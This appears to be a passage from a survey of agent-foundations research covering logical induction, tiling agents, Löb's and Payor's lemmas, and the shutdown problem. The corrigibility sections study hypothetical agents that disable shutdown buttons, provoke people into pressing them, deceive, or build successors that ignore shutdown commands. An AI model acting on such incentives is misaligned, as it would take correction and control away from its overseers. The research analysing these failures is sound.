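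*{ W(Σ<sub>i≤n</sub> T<sub>i</sub>(P)) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(D<sub>n</sub>) }*

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

The rule that gives every unsettled statement a probability of one half fails this test. Under it, each of the ten statements about the value of an uncalculated digit of π costs 50 cents, so a trader can sell one share of each and collect $5. At first there may be plausible worlds in which all ten statements are true, because the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone doesn't rule this out. In those worlds the trader owes $10 and is $5 down. But once the deductive process has established that exactly one of the statements is true, the trader owes $1 in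 every plausible world and is $4 up. It can then repeat the trade with other digits, without knowing any of them. After 1,000 rounds it has made $4,000 and has never been more than $5 down.

A simpler market could have paid out only when someone proved a sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that its prices would then measure how likely a sentence is to be provable, not how likely it is to be true. If neither a sentence nor its negation has a proof, both should be priced at zero. Valuing shares in plausible worlds avoids this. In each of those worlds, either the sentence or its negation is true, so the two prices should add up to $1.

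### How the algorithm finds the prices

A definition like this is useful only if some market can meet it, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm and proved that it produces a logical inductor for any deductive process.

The logical induction algorithm begins by listing traders. No program can determine in general whether another program will finish in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it reaches the time limit set by the polynomial. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list, and on day *n* the algorithm uses the first *n* entries.

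It then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so at least one copy has a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original would.

Next, the algorithm combines all the copies into one large trader, the *trading firm*. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, so trader 3 with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/32. The most the firm could lose is each copy's budget multiplied by its weight, which adds up to:

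*Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> 2<sup>−k−b</sup> · b = 2*

If any copy could make unlimited gains, the firm could too, since it would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most $2 on everything else.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can make almost nothing. Suppose there is only one sentence and the firm consists of two traders. After weighting, one of them buys 3(0.8 − *p*) shares when the price is *p* dollars, and the other buys 0.4 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. The firm's total order is:

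*3(0.8 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 2.8 − 4p*

At 50 cents the firm would buy 0.8 of a share, and at 90 cents it would sell 0.8. At 70 cents the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3, so the firm neither buys nor sells. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader gains 9 cents and the second loses 9; if false, the first loses 21 cents and the second gains 21. The firm breaks even either way. A trader that keeps losing uses up one budget after another, and its influence on prices shrinks.

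With many sentences, the firm's order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. One could adjust the prices by a rule that raises each by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the firm wants to sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm doesn't trade, except perhaps to buy shares for $1 or sell them for nothing, and it cannot profit from either.

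A computer may not be able to write these prices down exactly, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can make at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day *n*. The firm's total gains therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. So the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

Requiring orders to be continuous also resolves a paradox. Consider a sentence that is true if its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents, and false otherwise. If traders could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, there would be no price at which they stopped. Continuous orders can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which traders do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if there is one such sentence for each day, their prices on those days approach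 80 cents. The prices get so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on, and the proportion of the sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80 per cent. Probabilities therefore allow a stable answer for these self-referential sentences, although ordinary logic has no good way to assign a truth value to a sentence like "this sentence is false".

### Why good probabilities follow from the criterion

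Most proofs about logical inductors have the same form. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the defect, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

For example, the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of some sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40 cents and sell it once the price was above 60. It would make at least 20 cents each time and could never be down more than 40 cents. Its gains would be unlimited, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

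The full proof has to make this trader's orders continuous by having it buy gradually as the price falls and sell gradually as it rises. It also has to keep the trader from ever holding more than one share. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 could profit every time it sold and still fail to exploit the market, because its possible losses would keep growing.

A second property, *provability induction*, explains the name of the theory. Take a list of theorems *φ*<sub>1</sub>, *φ*<sub>2</sub>, *φ*<sub>3</sub> and so on that a program can write out quickly, even if their proofs are extremely long. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1:

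*P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → 1 as n → ∞*

A very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 whatever number it is given, even though the axioms are too weak to prove this in general. The statement "given the number *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it may require running the program, which could take far longer than *n* days. For all large enough *n*, the market nevertheless prices this statement at close to $1 by day *n*. Otherwise the price would fall short infinitely often by at least some fixed margin, say 5 cents. A trader could buy a share on one of these occasions, wait for the proof, and then look for the next opportunity. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than 95 cents at risk.

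Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas with little or no proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before anyone had proved it.

The example of the distant digit of π needs a slightly different trader, and the digit has to be very distant. A program can calculate the *n*th digit in a number of steps polynomial in *n*, so a logical inductor eventually prices the right answer at close to $1 by day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider the digit at position *A(n, n)*, where *A* is Ackermann's fast-growing function. By *n* = 4 this position is already far too large to write out. If no efficient method can predict these digits, and a tenth of them are 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price were below 8 cents infinitely often,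 a trader could buy a share each time, and about one share in ten would turn out to be worth $1, for an average gain of at least 2 cents a share. If the price were too high, a trader could sell instead.

So 10 per cent is a good probability for an uncalculated digit, even though the digit is not random, because no efficient bettor could make unlimited money by betting against that probability.

The prices of statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute settle strictly between $0 and $1. If one of these prices fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but would end up with an unlimited number of shares that are each worth $1 in some plausible world.

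Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 conditions that earlier writers had proposed for reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to meet two of them: a computer can carry it out, and nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten more turned out to follow, including the conditions that probabilities should match long-run frequencies and that a reasoner should know its own beliefs and trust its later beliefs over its present ones. Getting ten conditions from two is the main evidence that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning, though some of the ten hold only in the limit of infinite time.

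### What the theory leaves out

The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for that. Each time it tries a list of prices, it checks how much the trading firm could make under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. With 100 sentences, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, combinations to check for each list, and the algorithm may have to try an enormous number of lists.

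Another limit, which a faster computer would not remove, is that there is no computable rule for how long to wait before a logical inductor's prices become accurate. Suppose there were a rule that gave, for any theorem and any margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. People could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day when the price was lower than the rule allows for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds with a small enough margin. This would be a mechanical method for recognising theorems, of the kind that Church and Turing proved impossible.

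The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. If someone changed every price on day 23 of a logical inductor to zero, it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, so nobody could show that a market fails the criterion by looking at a finite stretch of its prices, however unreasonable they were.

The algorithm does not clearly meet five of the conditions. Haim Gaifman proposed one of them in 1964: as a reasoner checks more cases of a general statement, its confidence in the statement should approach certainty. No computable method can do this and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit. Two other conditions concern efficiency, and the algorithm fails both. A user cannot direct it to concentrate on one conjecture. It was unclear whether the algorithm met the last two conditions. One was that a reasoner should give sensible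 answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. For example, a mathematician in 1993 could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but since Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof in 1994, the logical answer has been that anything would follow.

This matters for decisions because an agent that is a known program will take only one action, so asking what would happen if it took another means asking what would follow from a false mathematical statement. A logical inductor has beliefs but no theory of action, and Garrabrant later showed that adding one is difficult. Suppose the agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills in the earlier discussion uses a logical inductor to estimate what it would get from each. It takes the bill with the higher estimate. An influential trader might bet that taking the $10 would bring the agent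 nothing, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $5. If the bet pushes the estimate for the $10 below that for the $5, the agent takes the $5 and the trader loses nothing. Whether the agent keeps making this mistake can depend on the order in which the algorithm happens to list the traders.

### Work that builds on it

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) restated the criterion and its main consequences more briefly in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Alex Flint's LessWrong post "Logical induction for software engineers" is an example of distillation. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, which looks for a way to bet on claims that nobody can ever settle, calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

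In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer tried to supply the missing theory of action. They proposed that a rational agent with limited computing power should test every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, each of them infinitely often, and follow the ones that lead to the rewards they predict. An agent like this would not take the $5 forever, because it would sometimes test the hypothesis that taking the $10 pays $10. It learns this by taking the $10, so the approach suits repeated decisions better than one-time decisions.

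Two proposals from September 2026 start from logical inductors. One defines an agent's actions as the events that happen whenever the agent believes they will. A logical inductor that controlled some equipment could notice that certain of its predictions always came true, and so learn which events were up to it. This would explain where the idea of an action comes from, whereas existing theories assume a list of actions. But a logical inductor's beliefs converge, so if having a choice means being unsure what one will do, the agent has less choice as its reasoning improves.

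The other proposal treats the order of the traders as a source of the agent's preferences. An agent that always takes the $5 is then making no mistake, because it prefers the $5. But the case was a puzzle only because the agent was assumed to want more money, and this proposal drops that assumption. That looks ad hoc unless the new idea of a preference also predicts what agents will do in other cases. Both proposals also leave the problem of speed unsolved. The criterion covers every efficient trader, so an algorithm that saves time by leaving out unpromising ones may no longer meet it. One suggested remedy is to require safety only against traders with short descriptions.

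### How it does by the criteria for progress

Logical induction is strongest when judged as a first answer to a question. Most of the 17 conditions came from decades-old papers, so the team could not simply have invented a test that its answer would pass. But the team did choose which conditions to collect, and its theory was not the first. Demski had published a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities are also consistent in the limit. Even a trivial method can eventually get theorems right by giving every sentence a probability of zero and changing it to one when a proof appears. Logical induction was new because it gave good probabilities *before* a proof arrived while also meeting so many of the other conditions.

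Logical induction also does well when judged by whether it yields impossibility theorems. The proof that nobody can compute a waiting time applies to every logical inductor, including those not yet designed, so researchers can stop looking for one with a computable waiting time.

The theory connects Gaifman's study of probabilities for logical sentences to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a predictor combines every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It also uses a theorem about fixed points to solve a problem about self-reference. These connections are real, since the proofs use each piece.

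Independent definitions of computation converged, but there is less sign of that here, since no rival account of logical uncertainty has turned out to be equivalent to logical induction. Part of the definition was also chosen for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues limited traders to polynomial time because it made the proofs easier, and a stricter limit would give a different, weaker kind of logical inductor.

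The evidence on whether the theory generates further work is mixed. People were still proposing new uses for logical induction ten years after the 2016 paper, so the commenter who thought it had solved its problem without helping anyone make further progress was too pessimistic. But those proposals mostly address gaps that the paper had already listed. The insight does pass to other people, since those who never worked at MIRI can check the proofs.

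Logical induction does worst on prediction, because a theory that allows any prices on any finite number of days makes no testable prediction about a real system. Garrabrant and colleagues did suggest an experiment, which was to choose a narrow subject and a small set of very fast traders, use a standard approximation method to find prices, and see whether the result learned to respect logical patterns. Success would show that the approach can be useful, but failure would not count against the theorems.

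### Why MIRI cared more that an answer existed

MIRI's enthusiasm puzzled people who judged the paper as engineering. Anna Salamon said MIRI got very excited about a result with only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and even tried "paranoidly" to make sure it was not dangerous before releasing it. The paper also helped MIRI's case with at least one major funder.

The algorithm's details show why Soares did not value it for its own sake. Someone could change the order of the traders, the weights on their budgets and the method of searching for prices, and still have a logical inductor. The algorithm matters mainly because it proves that the criterion can be met. This was worth knowing because reasonable-sounding conditions on logical uncertainty can contradict one another, as Gaifman's condition does with two others. Before 2016, researchers who failed to find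 a method that met the remaining conditions could not tell whether they had overlooked one or none existed.

MIRI also saw logical inductors as an interesting hint, though not a full answer, as to why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics. Such talk makes no sense under the standard rules of probability, which allow only certainty about anything provable. Under the logical induction criterion it does make sense, and some probabilities are better than others. MIRI thought this was relevant to AI because AI systems might well reason about mathematics in the same way.

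Shannon's perfect chess method was just as impractical, but it came with an approximation that programmers could test by playing games. Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor resembles practical methods that combine the predictions of many simple models, and Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that their theory would similarly help people eventually design reliable AI systems. Finding a workable approximation to logical induction was still an open problem as of the September 2026 proposals.

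## Self-trust and shutdown as cases of progress by obstacle

Logical induction gave researchers a method for a problem that had none. On two other topics from MIRI's 2014 agenda, researchers instead proved that the most natural method fails. One is self-trust, or how an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The other is shutdown, or how to design an agent that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to influence whether they do. An impossibility result is useful if it shows which assumption to change, and researchers have spent more than ten years changing assumptions in both cases.

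### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a toy version of the first problem. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. Its makers want it and every later program in the chain to take the chocolate. A cautious design accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is *good*, meaning that the successor takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. This design is safe as long as its proof system never proves anything false, but it rejects an exact copy of itself.

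Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described the general difficulty in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A design "tiles" if agents with that design approve the construction of similar agents, so that the pattern repeats. Suppose a parent agent knows that the child agent it builds will act only after proving that the action is safe. The parent can't check each action itself, because it can't predict what a smarter child will do. So it has to be able to infer that any action the child proves safe really is safe.

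Let □*x* mean that a proof system can prove *x*. If parent and child use the same system, the parent needs to know that □*x* → *x*, meaning that if the system can prove *x*, then *x* is true. Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the $5 and $10 bills, states that if a system can prove □*x* → *x*, then it can prove *x*. A system that could prove □*x* → *x* for every *x* could therefore prove everything, including that 1 = 2.

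The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and means "if *L* has a proof, then *x* is true", or *L* ↔ (□*L* → *x*). Any system that can do enough arithmetic contains such a sentence. The steps follow Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*:

1. □*L* → □(□*L* → *x*). A proof of *L* gives a proof of what *L* means.
2. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*x*). If the system can prove an implication and its "if" part, it can prove the rest.
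3. □*L* → □□*L*. If *L* has a proof, the system can check that proof and so prove that it exists.
4. □*L* → □*x*. This follows from 2 and 3.
5. □*x* → *x*. This is the assumption that the system vouches for its proofs of *x*.
6. □*L* → *x*. This follows from 4 and 5.
7. *L*. Line 6 is exactly what *L* means.
8. □*L*. Lines 1 to 7 are a proof of *L*.
9. *x*. This follows from 6 and 8.

Suppose the chocolate program could prove that it was good. It would then have proved that every successor it accepts is good, so that □(*Y* is good) → (*Y* is good) for any program *Y*. Let *Y* be a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, the system could prove that *Y* is good, which is false. A sound system therefore can't prove that the chocolate program is good, although people outside the system can see that the program is good.

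### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its child, with an extra axiom stating that the child's proofs are correct. The child then needs a still weaker system for its own child. With 100 such axioms to give up, the line ends after 100 generations. An infinite supply does not help, because each generation must get a smaller supply than the last, and any decreasing sequence of ordinals, the numbers that measure these supplies, is finite. Each generation can also prove fewer theorems than the last.

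Another idea is to call an action acceptable if it is safe *or* if the system can prove that it is acceptable. This definition guarantees that □(acceptable) → (acceptable), so by Löb's theorem the system can prove that any action is acceptable, however dangerous, without first proving that it is safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two designs that work in a technical sense. One uses an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next unless a certain number encodes a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. The systems never find such a proof, but each wrongly concludes that one exists. The other adds a number *k* that the agent knows nothing about. The agent trusts its child's proofs if *k* is above zero, and *k* falls by one with each generation. People outside the system know that *k* can be as large as they like. Soares called these technical victories and did not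 think either was a sensible way for a real agent to form beliefs.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose it has to press a button at some point but puts it off whenever it can prove that a successor will press the button. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one formal model, naive designs either fall into this "procrastination paradox" or can't justify even obviously safe changes to themselves.

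Payor's 2025 result changes what the agent has to prove. Under his new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. Write *G(Y)* for "*Y* is good" under the new definition, and let the program accept *Y* exactly when □*G(Y)*. The program takes the chocolate, so to approve a copy of itself it only has to prove that for every *Y*:

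*□G(Y) → □G(Y)*

This is trivially true. The new program also accepts the old design and every successor the old design would have accepted.

However, the program still can't prove that its later successors will take the chocolate, only that each will come with a proof. Someone who trusts the proof system can accept what each proof shows and conclude that every successor will take the chocolate, however long the chain. The proof system can't draw that conclusion itself, so the obstacle is now the decision to trust it, which someone else has to make. Payor calls the method brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that accepts a proof that a proof of goodness exists in place of the proof itself, although people who trust the system would see no harm in that.

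One commenter worried that Payor's self-referential definition might have many solutions, in which case programs using different ones would reject each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

Demski has questioned whether agents should have to prove each action safe. In *Seeking Collaborators*, posted in November 2024, he preferred agents that maximise expected value, with proofs about the safety of the system as a whole. He accordingly defines tiling without mentioning proof in *Understanding Trust*, where a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

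He, Hsia and Rapoport proved a theorem of this kind for updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. They showed that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction was meant to remove this assumption, and *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken it. Logical inductors come to trust their later beliefs only in the limit.

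### Payor's lemma and cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem prevents some forms of trust, but it can help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game once and can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will.

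Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than waiting forever. Let *x* be the statement that both cooperate. If *x* has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. This implication, □*x* → *x*, can be proved from their code, so by Löb's theorem *x* is provable and they cooperate. Their code need not match, and if the proof system is sound, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

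Payor later found a related result with a shorter proof. Payor's lemma states that if a system can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it can prove *x*. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma using a group of people, where *x* means that everyone cooperates. Critch calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, that is, if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will.

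1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, by ordinary logic.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption that verified trustworthiness is enough for the group to cooperate.
4. □*x* → *x*. From 2 and 3, the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Line 4 has a proof, so the group is verifiably trustworthy.
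6. *x*. From 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

This proof needs no self-referring sentence like *L*. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch used the lemma to prove that a group of programs will cooperate, and estimated that the proofs were about three times as efficient as proofs using Löb's theorem.

Payor's lemma is attractive mainly because it might extend to uncertain beliefs. Demski (2025) points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that Löb's theorem makes trusting one's belief in *x* equivalent to believing *x*. That can't hold for probabilities, since a forecaster may be confident that her forecasts are accurate while giving rain only a 5 per cent chance. Cooperation that relies on Löb's theorem can also fail when two programs use proof systems of different strengths, even if both systems are reliable.

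Demski tried to turn Payor's lemma into a general method for making decisions. When □ means provability, the result is closely related to a method based on Löb's theorem. But that relationship depends on Löb's theorem, so it would not carry over to probabilities, and he had not yet found a version that would. A commenter objected to his description of □*x* → *x* as "reliability", since acting on a belief can make a bad outcome happen. If depositors withdraw their money because they believe a bank will fail, their belief comes true, but they would have been better off believing otherwise.

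Kripke frames, which are diagrams of possible worlds joined by arrows, show why the lemma is simple. In a Kripke frame, □*x* is true in a world if *x* is true in every world that its arrows lead to. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation* proves the case where *x* is equivalent to □(□*x* → *x*). Suppose *x* is false in some world. Then an arrow leads from it to a second world where □*x* is true but *x* is false. For the same reason, an arrow leads from the second world to a third where *x* is false. But □*x* is true in the second world, so *x* must be true in the third, which is a contradiction.

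*Payor's Lemma*, a reference page on LessWrong, lists a March 2026 post that applies this method to two programs. The author reads the second world as one player imagining the other, and the third as that imagined opponent imagining the first player. The argument ends there, two steps from the starting world, whereas the author needed four steps with Löb's theorem. In the post's comments, the author runs into a limit when trying to design a program that cooperates with FairBots but exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. Such a program would have to prove how its opponent treats a program that always defects. But a proof system cannot prove that a FairBot of either kind defects in that match without assuming its own consistency, which no consistent system of this sort can prove, so the author gave up the design.

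### The shutdown problem

Shutdown raises a difficulty about what an agent wants rather than what it can prove. An agent that maximises expected utility can usually get more utility by continuing to run, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) asked whether an AI could be made indifferent to being switched off. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it misbehaved, and noted that a normal AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person.

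Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the idea into a three-step model. The agent takes an action *a*, people then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. It has a normal utility function *U<sub>N</sub>*, which may contain mistakes, and a second function *U<sub>S</sub>* that rewards safe shutdown. The problem is to combine these into a function that meets five conditions:

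1. The agent shuts down if people press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *U<sub>N</sub>*.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 50 on average, so the agent would rather disable it, even if doing so reduces the value of its work from 100 to 90. If shutdown is worth 300, the agent has a reason to provoke people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only until the value the agent expects from its work changes.

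Utility indifference adjusts the reward for each first action. If people don't press the button, the agent gets *U<sub>N</sub>*. If they do, it gets *U<sub>S</sub> + f(a)*, where:

*f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]*

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not people press the button. The table shows what goes wrong, using one choice about crane software and two about a coin toss. The agent can write software for its cranes that obeys shutdown commands, or save a little time by writing software that ignores them. The coin toss is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails, and a mechanical arm may press the button in response to the result.

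| First action | Expected *U<sub>N</sub>*, given no press | Expected *U<sub>S</sub>*, given a press | Adjustment *f* | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write crane software that obeys shutdown | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Write crane software that ignores shutdown | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | **100** |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses the button on tails | 10 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
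| Leave in place an arm that presses the button on heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove that arm | 5 | 0 | 5 | **5** |

In the first pair, the agent picks the software that ignores shutdown and so breaks condition 4. The dangerous cranes make a shutdown 1,010 points worse, but the adjustment cancels that loss and adds one point. The minus sign before *U<sub>S</sub>* in the formula causes this. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong reference page, gives the general warning to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

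In the second pair, the agent builds the arm and breaks condition 3. The arm doesn't make heads more likely, but if it presses the button on every tails, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. The agent therefore acts as though the arm prevented tails. In the third pair, the arm would shut the agent down after good luck, so the agent removes it and breaks condition 2. The same incentives could be dangerous on a larger scale. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

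The formula meets condition 1, because the adjustment does not depend on the final action. It meets condition 5 only in an odd sense, since the agent first acts as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues thought a better account of what actions cause might solve the problem with the coin. They considered condition 4 harder to meet, because it conflicts with condition 5. An agent that purely maximises *U<sub>N</sub>* will not give up anything to keep its cranes obedient.

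They also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent with a reason to deceive people would search for ways to deceive them that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compared adding these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### What later researchers changed

The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalized the difficulty. He proved that agents satisfying some conditions of rationality that seem mild will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. He proposed dropping completeness, the condition that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

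Suppose an agent has no preference between collecting 3 coins before an early shutdown and collecting 5 before a late one, and adding a coin to either option would not change this. Between runs of the *same* length, it prefers the one with more coins. If resisting shutdown costs one coin, the agent would end up with 2 coins in a short run or 4 in a long one. Each is worse than not resisting in a run of the same length, so the agent does not resist. This protects the shutdown button without a finely tuned reward, but developers would have to train the agent to lack preferences between runs of different lengths and keep it that way as it became more capable.

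Others changed the goal instead. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposed an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If it learned to escape human control, it would press its own shutdown button rather than harm anyone. This deliberately abandons condition 3. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms suggested abandoning condition 5 and training AI to defer to human control as its only objective. No other objective would then compete with obedience, but people would have to supply every other goal through their instructions.

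### Nayebi's guarantees

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the most ambitious claim to have met the original conditions. He first proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain class. These environments contain a shutdown action that earns zero reward, some catastrophes that the reward wrongly scores as positive, and an action that permanently replaces the reward with a number more than twice as high as any real one. It is not surprising that a reward-maximiser misbehaves when that last action is available.

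His alternative scores the agent separately on five things: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The earlier scores get much larger weights. Suppose the weights are 15, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, so after weighting, waiting is worth 30 points more. The other four scores together can change the total by at most 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26 points, so the agent always waits.

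For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights proposes an action, waits for people to approve it, says nothing false, and does as well at its task as those rules allow. His impossibility result doesn't apply here because the game has no action that replaces the reward. Separating the scores isn't the reason, since the agent still maximises one number, their weighted total. The truth score checks each statement by itself, so an agent could list ten real advantages of a plan and leave out a serious drawback, which Soares and colleagues would presumably count as manipulation.

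A second theorem covers several decisions in a row, with scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. Its assumptions are much more demanding. One is that the safety margins created by the weights all exceed:

*2B<sub>max</sub> · γ / (1 − γ)*

Here *B<sub>max</sub>* is the largest total score possible in one step, and *γ* is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and *B<sub>max</sub>* is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger, so the condition can hold only if *γ* is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward two steps ahead less than 1/81 as much as the same reward now, whereas agents that plan ahead usually need a discount factor close to 1.

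The theorem's limit on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term for each step. At *γ* = 1/9, this factor is about 436 million for ten steps. The limit is informative only if the agent's total error is smaller than its safety margin by at least this factor. A separate result concerns a meter that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. Even if the agent never fails, this result allows up to a 95 per cent chance that the meter gets close to 1 over ten steps.

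Nayebi also aims to guarantee that people are better off with the agent than without it. The guarantee assumes that people always switch the agent off when they expect its action to do more harm than shutdown would. The theorem about several decisions also requires the expected task score in the worst safe step to be at least as high as the highest possible score. This can be true only if every safe step is perfect, and even then the formula allows no error.

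The error has to be small in *every* situation, not just on average. The ratings in the earlier sham-plan example, which were wrong for one plan in 1,000, would violate this assumption. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of getting good data and evaluations. But an agent that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the situations where its learned scores are most wrong, which is also why Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties. The theorem meets condition 4 by stipulating that every new agent inherits the same five scores. That would be a sensible design rule, but the theorem doesn't show how to make an agent follow it when the agent could build a helper some other way.

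Nayebi accepts that an attacker could rewrite the scores. He also proves that no program can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Given any computer program, someone could build an agent that does something forbidden only if that program eventually stops. A perfect safety checker could then decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. This rules out a checker that works for all agents over unlimited time, but people could still prove that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

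He argues for using only a few scores because, by another of his theorems, aligning an AI with a very large number of values takes an impractical amount of information. In the comments on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a reader replied that some information is much easier to get than the rest. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, has already received roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which is more than it can store.

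### Which obstacles moved

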